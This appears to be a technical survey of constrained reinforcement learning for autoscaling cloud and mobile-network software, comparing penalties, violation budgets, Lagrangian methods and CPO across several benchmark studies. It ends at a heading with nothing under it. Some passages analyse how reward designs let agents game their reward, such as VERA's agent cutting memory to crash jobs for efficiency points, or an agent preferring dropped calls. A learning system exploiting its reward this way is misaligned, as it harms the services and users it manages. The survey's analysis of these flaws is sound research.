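# Constrained reinforcement learning for configuring and scaling computing systems: how unsafe actions are limited during learning

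## How a learning agent manages a computing system, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent still maximizes reward but must keep some separately measured harm within a stated bound. Researchers have applied both to managing computing systems, which involves repeatedly deciding how many copies of an application to run, how much memory to give each copy, which machine to run each copy on, and how to configure the application's database.

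Hand-tuned rules make most of these decisions today. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) conclude in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* that production systems still do not use learned controllers at scale, despite more than a decade of research. A learned controller can learn the patterns of a particular workload and act ahead of them, whereas a rule responds to current measurements and an engineer has to retune it for every application. But an agent learns what a bad action does by taking it, and on a live system a bad action can slow the service, crash a server or lose data.

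### A day at a small web shop

Suppose a shop sells concert tickets online. Each running copy of its program, called a replica, can serve 50 requests a second with its processor fully busy. Overnight, about 40 requests arrive each second, and two replicas handle them comfortably. By nine in the morning, the rate is 90 a second. At noon, the shop emails its customers about a new concert, and the rate jumps to 240. In the evening, it falls to 60.

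Requests queue and pages load slowly if the shop runs too few replicas, but it pays for idle machines if it runs too many. An autoscaler is a controller that keeps adjusting the number of replicas, or the processor time and memory each one gets.

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design for a learning autoscaler. Every 15 seconds the agent reads the *state*, which consists of six numbers: processor use, memory use, request rate, error rate, the current number of replicas, and the 95th-percentile latency (the time within which 95% of requests get an answer). Its *action* is to change the number of replicas by at most two, keeping the total between one and ten. Other agents control more settings. The autoscaling agent in *AWARE* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues) also sets processor and memory limits, and an agent that tunes a database changes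 configuration settings such as the size of its memory buffer.

The *reward* combines the shop's two concerns into one number. In Zhang and colleagues' design, before they rescale it for training, each step subtracts 0.01 for every running replica, plus 1 if the service missed its performance target. Three replicas score −0.03 when pages are quick and −1.03 when they are slow. Eight replicas with quick pages score −0.08. A single slow step therefore lowers the total reward as much as running one extra replica for 100 steps, or 25 minutes.

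A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on the state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over a whole run of steps, called an episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less. The sum matters because actions have delayed effects. For example, a replica added at 11:59 costs money immediately but helps only when the noon rush arrives.

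### What counts as slow

Operators express performance targets as service-level objectives (SLOs), each of which sets a target value for a measured quantity. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example that 99% of requests, averaged over one minute, finish in under 100 milliseconds. The target uses a percentage because an average can hide slow requests. In another of Google's examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but one in twenty takes 20 times as long. Performance also tends to drop sharply once load passes a certain level, so a small shortage of capacity can make performance much worse.

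Google advises operators to set an error budget, a rate at which a service may miss its SLO. Demanding that the service meet its SLO all of the time slows change and forces expensive, overcautious designs. The standard formulation of constrained learning, described below, also includes a budget for failure.

### The rules a learning agent has to beat

Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running packaged programs across a cluster of machines. Its Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA) changes the number of replicas, which Kubernetes calls pods. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it runs every 15 seconds by default and computes:

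desired replicas = current replicas × (current reading ÷ target reading), rounded up

Suppose the ticket shop has a target of 70% processor use. Overnight the formula gives 2 × 40/70 = 1.1, which rounds up to two, so the shop keeps its two replicas. At nine it gives 2 × 90/70 = 2.6, so the shop goes to three. At noon, 240 requests a second reach three replicas that can serve only 150. If each replica can use only its own allotment of processor time, measured use cannot exceed 100%, and the formula gives 3 × 100/70 = 4.3, or five replicas. Five can serve 250 requests a second, barely more than arrive, so the queue that has built up shrinks slowly and customers keep waiting. The formula gives 5 × 100/70 = 7.1, or eight replicas, only once all five are running and still saturated. *VERA* (2026) criticizes threshold rules in general for reacting only after utilization has crossed a limit and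 for needing manual tuning for each application.

Two rules help keep the HPA from changing the number of replicas too often. It does nothing if the reading is within 10% of the target, and before removing replicas it uses the highest replica count it recommended in the past five minutes. The shop keeps its noon capacity for five minutes after the rush, so the autoscaler doesn't delete replicas and recreate them moments later. Operators also set a minimum and maximum number of replicas.

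These details can decide whether a learned autoscaler looks good, so beating a weak rule is little evidence that learning helps. Khilji and colleagues took a published learning autoscaler, fed it readings that were ten seconds old, and compared it with two rules on the same 30 stretches of workload. The learned controller beat a bare threshold rule by 965 cost units, but it beat an equivalent of the HPA, with its tolerance band and its delay before scaling down, by only 23. The HPA equivalent had the lower cost when readings were up to date and traffic was normal.

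The Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA) changes the size of each replica, not the number of replicas. According to Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling*, it recommends processor and memory allotments based on past use, including occasions when a program ran out of memory, and the operator can set bounds on these recommendations. Applying them may require shutting down a replica and starting a new one, although newer modes can resize a running replica. Unlike the HPA, the VPA must be installed separately. *ScaleBench* (2026) reports that Kubernetes deployments still commonly rely on the HPA, with scaling based on processor use.

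### Why trial and error is costly on a live service

An untrained policy acts more or less at random. To improve, the agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, which is called *exploration*. It has to keep exploring to some degree to find anything better than its current policy.

Suppose the shop is running five replicas at noon, when 240 requests arrive each second and the replicas can serve 250. The agent tries removing two replicas. Capacity falls to 150 requests a second, so the queue grows by 90 a second and reaches 1,350 after one 15-second step. The agent then restores the two replicas, but five replicas clear only ten more requests a second than arrive, so the queue takes another 135 seconds to empty, or longer if the new replicas are slow to start. The agent keeps receiving bad rewards after it has corrected its mistake, which makes it harder to learn which action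 caused them.

In a simulator, none of this matters because the program resets the queue to zero and starts another episode. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) draw the same contrast in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* and describe a worse outcome on the live system, where the agent may build up a backlog that it can never clear, which also prevents it from learning much.

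Qiu and colleagues compared FIRM, an existing learning autoscaler, with a rule-based approach on a five-machine Kubernetes cluster running workloads modelled on industrial ones. In its first 100 training episodes, each 100 decisions long, FIRM caused about 56 times as many SLO violations as the rule-based approach. In episodes 301 to 400 it still caused about ten times as many. Processor utilization in the first 100 episodes was also about a third lower than under the rule-based approach, so FIRM wasted capacity while missing its targets.

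Training an agent in a simulator and then deploying the finished policy reduces the risk of exploring on a live system but does not remove it. *KIS-S* (2025) uses this approach for services that run on graphics processors, because training on production systems is slow and risky. Khilji and colleagues argue that no simulator fully reproduces queueing, competition for shared hardware and the behaviour of other tenants. Workloads also change after deployment. Mao and colleagues hold that offline training can never cover every such change, and *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud* (Garí, Monge and colleagues, 2020) warns that policies learned offline tend to become obsolete. An agent that has to adapt on the live system must therefore explore there, at least a little.

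### From a penalty to a budget

The reward already discourages slow pages, so it may seem that nothing more is needed. The difficulty is that a reward is a single sum, and anything in it can be traded for anything else. The agent that Qiu and colleagues studied receives

r = α · SP · |R| + (1 − α) · (sum of the utilizations of the resources in R)

where R is the set of resources, |R| is how many there are, and α sets the balance between speed and thrift. SP is the target latency divided by the measured latency, capped at 1. Take two resources, processor and memory, and set α to one half. A service that answers on time with both resources 40% busy earns 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4. A service that takes twice the permitted time with both resources fully busy earns 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. The slow service wins. A higher α would reverse this particular result, but the operator has to find the right value, and the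 agent may do its damage before anyone notices that the value was wrong.

An operator who can accept 50 slow steps a day should be able to specify that limit directly, without guessing which penalty per slow step would produce it. Khilji and colleagues go further and call it a category error to encode an SLO as one term in a reward, since an SLO is something the system must meet. That is too strong if it means that no violation is ever acceptable, given Google's advice on error budgets.

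A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, lets the operator do that. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget d. Writing π for the policy and E for the expected value when the agent follows it, the problem is

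maximize over π: E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

with both sums running over the steps t of an episode. Many versions also shrink later terms by a discount factor. For the ticket shop, let c be 1 in every step that misses the SLO and 0 otherwise, and let an episode be one day. A day has 5,760 steps of 15 seconds, so d = 50 allows slightly under 1% of them to be slow. Money no longer enters into it. A policy that expects 60 slow steps is out, however cheap it is to run.

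### Three promises that sound alike

"The agent respects the limit" can mean different things. For example, three agents could each run the shop for ten days, learning for the first four days before the operator freezes their policies.

| | Slow steps, days 1–4 | Slow steps, days 5–10 | Average per day | At most 50 a day on average? | None at any step? | None by the finished policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
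| Agent A | 0 | 400, all on day 6 | 40 | yes | no | no |
| Agent B | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent C | 900, 500, 150, 50 | 0 | 160 | no | no | yes |

Agent A satisfies *average safety* if the ten-day average is a fair estimate of the expected value in the CMDP. Its customers still had 100 minutes of slow pages on one day, because an average doesn't capture how violations cluster. Some formulations address this by limiting a probability. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists one that keeps the total cost within budget with at least a stated probability. Agent A would fail a requirement to stay under 50 minutes on 95% of days.

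Only Agent B delivers *per-step safety*, which requires the cost to stay below its threshold at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the strict version as a requirement that holds with probability 1, and note that it usually lowers the reward an agent can achieve. The shop would probably have to pay for its noon capacity all night, in case a surge came early. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm a violation would cause. A slow page is a temporary annoyance. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, consider equipment such as data-centre cooling units, where certain limits must never be broken. Data loss must likewise never happen.

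Agent C offers *after-training safety*. The shop's customers sat through 1,600 slow steps during its training, more than six and a half hours, yet a paper that tested only the finished policy would report zero violations. Much of constrained reinforcement learning offers only this kind of safety. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that policy-gradient methods for CMDPs, which improve a policy by small repeated adjustments, guarantee safety only approximately and only after enough learning. In Wachi and colleagues' table of methods and their proofs, DOPE is the only method that learns online under the average constraint and has a guarantee covering training. Nearly all the methods they list for the strict per-step constraint have such a guarantee.

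Such guarantees require some prior knowledge, since an agent that knows nothing cannot tell which first action is safe. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe, along with its expected cost. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the agent knows how the system moves from state to state and must learn only the rewards and costs. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) begins with a policy trained offline, and in its hardware experiment the agent improved on that policy while satisfying the constraint throughout learning. Computing systems offer a fair amount of such prior knowledge. A rule such as the HPA can serve as a starting policy, although its record at noon shows that it is not always safe. Khilji and colleagues also point out that the system's interface fixes the immediate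 meaning of each action in advance, so the agent does not need to learn from data that a replica cannot go on a machine without room for it.

### Where a limit can act

A designer can limit unsafe actions in five ways. The first is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each violation. The second is to build the limit into the learning objective as the budget of a CMDP, which training often enforces with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the agent exceeds the budget. The third is an action filter, which passes, changes or blocks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the system. The fourth is a fallback controller, a simple trusted rule that takes over when the agent can't be trusted. The fifth is to restrict exploration to configurations that the evidence so far suggests are safe.

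## Autoscalers that only pay a penalty for violations: the RLScale-Bench tests of 2026

Most learned autoscalers handle safety only through the reward. The agent may take any action its interface allows, and its reward drops if the service then misses its service-level objective (SLO). RLScale-Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests six widely used learning algorithms this way. Earlier studies disagreed about whether learned autoscalers beat rule-based ones. Some reported savings of 30%, while others found that rules performed about as well. Zhang and colleagues attributed the disagreement to weak baselines, single training runs and a narrow choice of traffic, and designed the benchmark to avoid all three.

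### What a violation costs

Zhang and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.01 for each replica in each step and 1 for a violation, so running one more replica for one step raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a violation by more than one percentage point. Preventing a violation justifies at most 100 extra replica-steps (one replica running for one step). The benchmark allows at most ten replicas, so those 100 replica-steps must be spread over time, for example as five extra replicas for five minutes.

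Suppose the ticket shop's staff email customers every day at an unknown time between 11:30 and noon. Holding eight replicas instead of three for that half hour adds 5 × 120 = 600 replica-steps, which lowers the reward by 6. If the shop stays at three and reacts once the rush begins, four steps are slow, which lowers the reward by 4. An agent that has learned this reward perfectly will therefore make customers wait for a minute each day, because that is the best policy under the penalties the operator set. If the penalty for each violation were 2 instead of 1, waiting would lower the reward by 8, and the agent would hold eight replicas.

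With a replica price of c and a violation penalty of λ, the break-even point is c/λ. For c = 0.01:

| Penalty λ | An extra replica for one step pays if it cuts the chance of a violation by more than | Most replica-steps worth spending to prevent one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 percentage points | 10 |
| 1 | 1 percentage point | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 percentage points | 10,000 |

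A high enough penalty λ can rule out some trades between replicas and violations, but any finite λ leaves some risks small enough to be worth taking. A test run in the benchmark lasts 240 steps, so running ten replicas throughout instead of one lowers the total reward by 9 × 240 × 0.01 = 21.6. Once λ exceeds 21.6, no saving within a run can outweigh a violation that is certain to happen. But if the full saving brings only a 1% risk of a violation, λ has to exceed 2,160 to deter the agent.

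The agent also receives the penalty only after a violation. A higher penalty may help an exploring agent learn faster, but it does not block the actions that cause violations.

A penalty also doesn't let the operator choose how many violations to allow. Suppose the shop has only two possible policies. Running three replicas all day gives 80 slow steps a day, and running four gives 10. The fourth replica costs 57.6 a day and prevents 70 slow steps, so the agent chooses three replicas when λ is below 0.82 and four when it is above. An operator who can accept 50 slow steps a day either gets too many or pays for more safety than needed. A CMDP with a budget of 50 would run four replicas on three days out of seven, which averages 50 slow steps a day. No value of λ makes that mixture score better than both of the simple policies.

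*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, proves a related result with a one-variable example. The task is to minimize cos x plus a penalty proportional to sin x, for x between 0 and π/2. Whatever the size of the penalty, the minimum lies at one end of the range, but the solution that just meets the constraint lies in between.

### Six algorithms against one rule

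RLScale-Bench runs in a simulator that Zhang and colleagues calibrated with measurements from a Kubernetes test cluster. A simulated replica reaches 75% processor use at 100 requests a minute. A step violates the SLO if the 95th-percentile latency reaches 500 milliseconds or the error rate reaches 5%. There are six traffic patterns:

- steady traffic of about 100 requests a minute
- a wave between 50 and 200, repeating every ten minutes
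- a random walk between 30 and 250
- random bursts of up to 300
- a steady climb from 50 to 250
- one sudden jump from 80 to 240 and back

Each algorithm trained only on the random walk, for 50,000 steps, or almost nine days of simulated operation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, then tested the finished policies on all six patterns for one simulated hour each. They compared the policies with the HPA formula at a target of 70% processor use and with a controller that acts at random. With eight controllers, six patterns and five seeds, there were 240 runs.

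The table lists the average violation figures for the HPA rule, the random controller and two of the algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO improves a policy in deliberately small steps, and SAC adds a bonus for keeping actions varied.

| Traffic | HPA rule | Random | PPO | SAC | Extra cost of PPO over the rule | Extra cost of SAC over the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
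| Steady | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Wave | 0 | 152.3 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Random walk | 10.8 | 115.7 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Bursts | 30.0 | 33.4 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| Climb | 0 | 216.2 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Sudden jump | 15.0 | 68.8 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

Learning clearly helped on bursty traffic, where four of the six algorithms had fewer violations than the rule. PPO had 54% fewer, at a 24% higher cost. On the random walk, only SAC did better than the rule. On the steady, wave and climb patterns, the rule had no violations, so the agents' extra replicas had none to prevent. On the sudden jump, the rule's 15.0 was lower than every algorithm's average, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the best agents beat the rule there too.

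These figures are safer to use for comparing controllers than as absolute amounts. The violation figures cannot be plain counts of slow steps, because some reach 989 in a run of 240 steps. The rule's 10.8 also has no variation across five runs, so every run scored 10.8, which is not a whole number. The table also lists a cost of $0.0011 where one replica running for 240 steps at $0.01 each should cost $2.40. The ranking of the controllers still holds if every row is scaled the same way.

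Two algorithms, DDPG and TD3, failed badly. Both produce a continuous number, which the benchmark sorts into five bins, one for each permitted change in replicas. Small adjustments within a bin have no effect, so the algorithm gets little guidance on how to improve. Zhang and colleagues blame this mismatch and add that short training may also have contributed. DDPG ended up running a single replica with every seed and had 988.6 violations on the climb, where the rule had none. TD3's average violations were three fifths of DDPG's on every changing pattern. This ratio and TD3's average cost are consistent with three seeds stuck at one replica and two at the maximum of ten. Both agents were penalized for violations throughout training but failed to learn from the penalty, and there was no other safeguard to protect the service from a bad policy.

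Since the agents trained only on the random walk, the other five patterns also test how they handle unfamiliar traffic. PPO had no violations on the three calmer patterns but did worse on bursts and the sudden jump, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a failure to extrapolate. However, the rule is not trained and also did badly on those two patterns, so they may just be harder. Training one agent on bursts and comparing it with the others would have distinguished between the two explanations.

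The benchmark has no violation figures for the 50,000 training steps. The random controller behaves much like an untrained policy, so its results give a rough idea of violations in the early steps. On the random walk, it had almost 11 times as many violations as the rule and cost 84% more. FIRM's training on a real cluster, described in the previous section, also suggests that violations are frequent early on.

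### Other ways of setting the price

If the right penalty is hard to choose in advance, it could rise whenever the service is in trouble. *SLA-MORL* (Mostafa, Mohan and Wang, 2025) tries this on jobs that train machine-learning models on a shared cluster. Its agent adds or removes one graphics processor and one processor core at a time. For a job whose owner cares most about speed, the reward gives time a weight of 0.6, cost 0.1 and efficient use of hardware 0.3. When the job misses its time target, the time weight grows by up to 0.5, depending on how bad the miss is, and the system rescales the weights to add up to 1. At most, time ends up with 0.73 and cost with 0.07, so time counts 11 times as much as cost instead of six times. The agent is still only penalized for violations, and the ratio cannot go any higher. If a job with equal weights misses its time and cost targets equally badly,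 both weights grow by the same amount and their ratio stays the same.

The agent met its targets in 61.8% of cases when time had priority, 77.1% when cost did and 82.1% in the balanced mode. Fixing the weights lowered compliance by 31% on average, so adjusting them seems to help. Mostafa and colleagues let the agent learn on a real cluster, where it took some random actions, but they do not separate violations during learning from later ones.

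*Learning to Remember* (Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, 2026) describes an agent that scales small functions run on demand close to users. Its reward has fixed weights of 0.55 for latency, 0.25 for processor use, 0.12 for successful requests and 0.08 for stability. The latency score runs from 1 down to −1, so going from the best to the worst latency lowers the reward by 0.55 × 2 = 1.10. The stability score drops by half a point per replica when the number of replicas changes by more than two. Adding 28 replicas at once therefore lowers the reward by 0.08 × 14 = 1.12, slightly more than going from the best to the worst latency for one step. The agent can make a jump of this size because up to 100 replicas are available, but it has to make up the lost reward later.

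The finished policy kept average latency within the 50-millisecond limit in 98.8% of steps, compared with 43.5% for an HPA. Training also ran on real clusters, with 2,500 one-minute steps of replayed traffic per seed. Shaikh and colleagues state that their figures come only from the test phase, with exploration switched off.

*SAIR* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scales pipelines that pass each request through several stages, such as preparing an image and then classifying it. Its agent is a general-purpose language model. The prompt contains up to 15 past situations, each with the action taken and the resulting reward, and the model proposes the next action. This method is called in-context reinforcement learning. The model's parameters never change, so any improvement comes from better examples in the prompt.

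Language models often explore too little, so SAIR replaces the model's choice with a random action 15% of the time at first. That share falls to 5% after about 22 decisions and stays there. With a decision every 30 seconds, the system then takes about 144 random actions a day.

The penalty grows with the square of the latency, so it is 0.21 for a response 10% over the limit and 3 for one at twice the limit. But the system cuts off the total reward at −2, so beyond roughly twice the limit, a slower response doesn't lower the reward any further. Shaikh and colleagues' latency score likewise stops at −1, and Zhang and colleagues apply the same penalty for half a second as for a minute. In any of these designs, an agent already well over the limit has little or no immediate incentive to keep latency from getting worse.

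SAIR also has hard limits. A validator, a simple action filter, checks every action, including random ones. It keeps each stage between one and eight replicas, allows a change of at most two replicas per decision, and makes the system wait 60 seconds between scale-ups and 120 seconds between scale-downs. These checks cover only the size and timing of an action, so they would still let a random action remove a replica from an overloaded stage.

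SAIR learns while running on a live test system, so its published latencies include the learning period. In three pairs of five-minute runs, the 99th-percentile latency averaged 136.4 milliseconds when SAIR started with an empty memory and 132.7 when its memory was preloaded. The difference is small, but Su and colleagues note that the service started with adequate resources, so early mistakes were unlikely to do much harm. About 30% of decisions earned a negative reward. SAIR discards these, so the model has no record of its failures. In a separate test, keeping them raised latency by 12%. Su and colleagues do not report how many SLO violations occurred during learning.

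*VERA*, which sets memory limits for long scientific computing jobs, deals with a more serious failure than a slow response. If a job needs more memory than its limit, the operating system kills it and all its progress can be lost. Every two seconds, the agent can move the limit by up to 10%. It earns about 1 point per step for keeping the limit just above what the job needs, and loses 2 to 4 points if the limit is too low. Four good steps, or eight seconds, therefore offset the penalty for the worst crash. VERA's designers realized that an agent could come out ahead on reward by cutting the limit aggressively, crashing the job and then collecting rewards for efficiency.

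They ended the episode at the crash, so that the agent loses all later rewards. Each later reward counts 1% less than the one before, so earning 1 point per step over a long job is worth up to 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 points. Losing those points deters the agent far more than the penalty of 4. But the loss shrinks as the job nears its end. Ten steps before the finish, a crash loses the agent only about ten points, even though a crash that late destroys the most work.

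A further penalty discourages the agent from trimming memory while a job is starting up. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.75 cut the share of spare memory that the agent reclaimed from 31.6% to 9.6%. Crashes fell from one in 100 runs to none, a difference too small to prove anything. The crashes were also hypothetical, because VERA learned from recorded jobs and, in the test on a live cluster, only logged its limits while each job ran under its original one. Neither stage could harm a real job, and *VERA* reports no violations from training.

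### How much these results can prove

Khilji and colleagues argue that research on learned controllers cannot yet show whether learning improves on the rules that operators use. Besides the autoscaler described in the previous section, they retested two learned job schedulers, DeepRM and Decima. Before running the tests, they registered nine predictions that learned controllers would degrade more than simple rules under delayed readings, heavier workloads or corrupted inputs. Seven of the nine predictions failed, but this is weaker evidence for learning than it appears, because Khilji and colleagues found that several results mainly reflected how badly the comparison rules performed.

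Other results were hard to reproduce. Decima's designers reported a 21% improvement over tuned rules on a physical cluster, but the released code includes only a simulator, in which Khilji and colleagues measured a 3.0% improvement over the best rule supplied with it. Results also depended on whether the learned autoscaler kept learning during the test. Its cost was 204 when it did and 609 when they froze its policy. Freezing the policy also reversed the result of the comparison under delayed readings.

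They attribute these problems to publishing incentives, which favour papers that report improvements over convenient baselines. The technical failings are well documented, but three systems, two of them from overlapping teams, are weak evidence about the incentives of a whole field. The newer papers provide another test of the argument, starting with their choice of baselines.

Zhang and colleagues do fairly well. They use a realistic HPA target, although they don't describe any of the HPA's protections against overreacting. Su and colleagues tuned the HPA for each application. Mostafa and colleagues compare their agent only with fixed allocations and simpler versions of itself, and they report no repeated runs. The fixed allocations in their main comparison met between 17% and 39% of targets. But the gap is much smaller in another of their tables, where a one-off allocation based on the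 workload has a compliance score of 59.1 and the agent has 73.4. Their results section also contains a leftover chatbot disclaimer, which suggests that nobody proofread it carefully.

*VERA* compares its agent with the Vertical Pod Autoscaler, which relies on past usage, using jobs that have no usage history. The autoscaler's recommendations would have been too low in 30 of 100 runs. Thirteen of those runs came from a type of job for which it produced no usable recommendation.

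Shaikh and colleagues' agent chooses a processor-use target for the HPA instead of setting the number of replicas directly. The trained policy chose 30% in most steps. They compared it with an HPA fixed at 50%, which they ran once on one of the two clusters. An HPA fixed at 30% would have been the obvious comparison. Without it, the improvement could come largely from a lower target that an engineer could have set by hand.

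Khilji and colleagues also want researchers to report each kind of harm separately, because a weighted sum can hide one of them. The autoscaler they retested gave configuration changes a weight of only 0.01. It made about 1,500 changes per test window, against 56 for a threshold rule, but this difference barely affected the total cost. Shaikh and colleagues do report changes separately, and their agent made almost ten times as many replica changes as the HPA.

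| Paper | Where the agent learned | What its violation figures cover |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulator | Finished policy only |
| Mostafa and colleagues | Real cluster | Learning not reported separately |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Two real clusters | Finished policy only |
| Su and colleagues | Live test system | Latency includes learning, but no violation count |
| *VERA* | Recorded jobs | Finished policy, with its limits never applied |

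Khilji and colleagues mention the risk of exploration but do not test it, and their proposed standards do not require reporting violations during training. None of the five papers reports the number of these violations separately, so none can show that a penalty protects a service while the agent is learning. Designers could easily count them, since a system that penalizes its agent for violations has to detect them as they happen.

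## Scaling mobile-network software under a budget for violations

In *Safe RL for Core Network autoscaling*, Long and Fraysse (2024), of the telecom operator Orange, counted failures during learning. Their agents scale a mobile core network, the software that registers phones and sets up their calls and data sessions. Most of these agents have a budget for violations, as in the CMDP described in the first section, rather than a fixed penalty alone.

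### Orange's core network as a constrained problem

The agents train in a simulator called CoreNetTwin, whose traffic comes from a month of real internet phone calls. At each step, the agent observes how many virtual machines are running, how much memory they use and how heavy the traffic is. It then adds a machine, removes one or does nothing. Up to 100 machines are available.

A simulated machine can crash if phones connect too quickly. The risk grows once the rate of new connections, called the attach rate, passes 3.2. Long and Fraysse based this threshold on the sizing recommendations for Magma, an open-source mobile core.

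The reward depends on the number of dropped sessions, D, and the fraction of memory in use, M:

- if any sessions are dropped, −D, but never below −10
- if none are dropped and M is at most 0.7, 1 − |0.7 − M|
- if none are dropped and M is above 0.7, −2M

The cost is zero when the attach rate is 3.2 or less. Above 3.2, the cost is the excess, capped at 10. A crash also has a cost of 10. The agent's budget is 2 for each batch of 640 steps, which covers nearly a day of traffic. Training lasts 48,000 steps, or 75 batches, so an agent that stays within its budget on average can crash at most 15 times.

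Dropped calls still affect the reward but don't count towards the budget, so the agent can offset them with gains elsewhere in the reward. When memory is full, a step that drops one call scores −1 and a step that drops none scores −2, so the agent does slightly better by dropping a call.

Long and Fraysse compare ordinary PPO, which has no violation budget and receives a reward of −10 for a crash, with four versions that have a budget. PPO-Lag and PPO-PIDLag learn how heavily to penalize violations. IPO adds a term to the training objective that falls steeply as violations approach the budget, and P3O replaces the budget with a penalty function.

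### Learning the price of a violation

The Lagrangian method, which PPO-Lag uses, turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by charging the agent for its cost. The charge per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch and add up the reward and the cost.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward − λ × cost.
3. Change λ according to whether the cost was over or under budget.

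The third step uses the rule

new λ = max(λ + η × (cost − budget), 0)

where η sets how quickly the price moves. The operator chooses the budget, and the algorithm searches for the price that enforces it.

The ticket shop from the earlier sections has a budget of 50 slow steps a day and two possible policies. Three replicas give 80 slow steps a day and four give 10. The agent prefers four once the price λ is above 0.82. Suppose λ starts at 0.5, η is 0.01, and the agent switches to the better policy as soon as the price changes.

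| Day | Price | Replicas | Slow steps | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 80 | 0.5 + 0.01 × (80 − 50) = 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3 | 80 | 0.8 + 0.01 × (80 − 50) = 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 4 | 10 | 1.1 + 0.01 × (10 − 50) = 0.7 |

On day 4, the penalty is too low again, so the agent goes back to three replicas. The next four updates bring the penalty to 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and then the seven-day pattern repeats. The learned penalty therefore leads the agent to run four replicas on three days out of seven, the mixture from the previous section that no fixed penalty could produce. But the shop still exceeds its budget on the other four days.

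Violations occur early because the penalty for them rises only after the agent has gone over budget. If the shop started with a penalty of 2, the agent would run four replicas for the first three days while the penalty fell. This would postpone the violations but use capacity that the budget does not require. Long and Fraysse warn that a high starting penalty or a large η can lead to low rewards, while low values can lead to violations.

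A neural-network policy also takes many updates to respond to a new penalty weight for violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that proofs that Lagrangian methods eventually satisfy the constraint assume the weight changes more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

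The penalty weight on violations can oscillate because it is a running total of how far past violations exceeded the budget. When violations start to fall after a period above budget, the weight keeps rising until they reach the budget, so it peaks when the agent no longer needs extra pressure. Violations then drop well below budget, the weight slowly falls, and the agent starts taking risks again. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the weight and the violations oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a controller that reacts only to accumulated error.

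To damp the swings, they add two terms to the penalty weight. One is proportional to how far violations currently exceed the budget, and the other depends on how fast violations are increasing. The weight then rises as soon as violations start to increase. PPO-PIDLag uses this method and is named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers common in engineering. The method adds settings that someone has to tune for each task.

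*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillation further by estimating the disturbances that affect the cost, though only in simulated environments. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls instability a widely recognized difficulty even with a single multiplier.

### Limiting each update instead

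*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm that checks the expected cost of a new policy before adopting it. CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies, then chooses the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within budget. The estimates get worse as the new policy moves away from the current one, so CPO considers only policies within a distance δ of the current policy, a set called the trust region. The distance measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ on average.

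Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the new policy can exceed the budget by at most

√(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in any state's expected long-run cost caused by taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives 1,400 × ε. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless once ε reaches about 0.07. Making δ a hundred times smaller tightens the bound only tenfold, and the policy then changes very slowly. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update, which CPO approximates. The stricter update never exceeds the budget if the first policy is within it, but its steps are too small to be practical.

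In practice, CPO has not clearly outperformed Lagrangian methods, which learn a penalty weight for constraint violations. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better. Long and Fraysse note that CPO takes more computation, and they built all their agents on PPO.

### Crashes while Orange's agents learned

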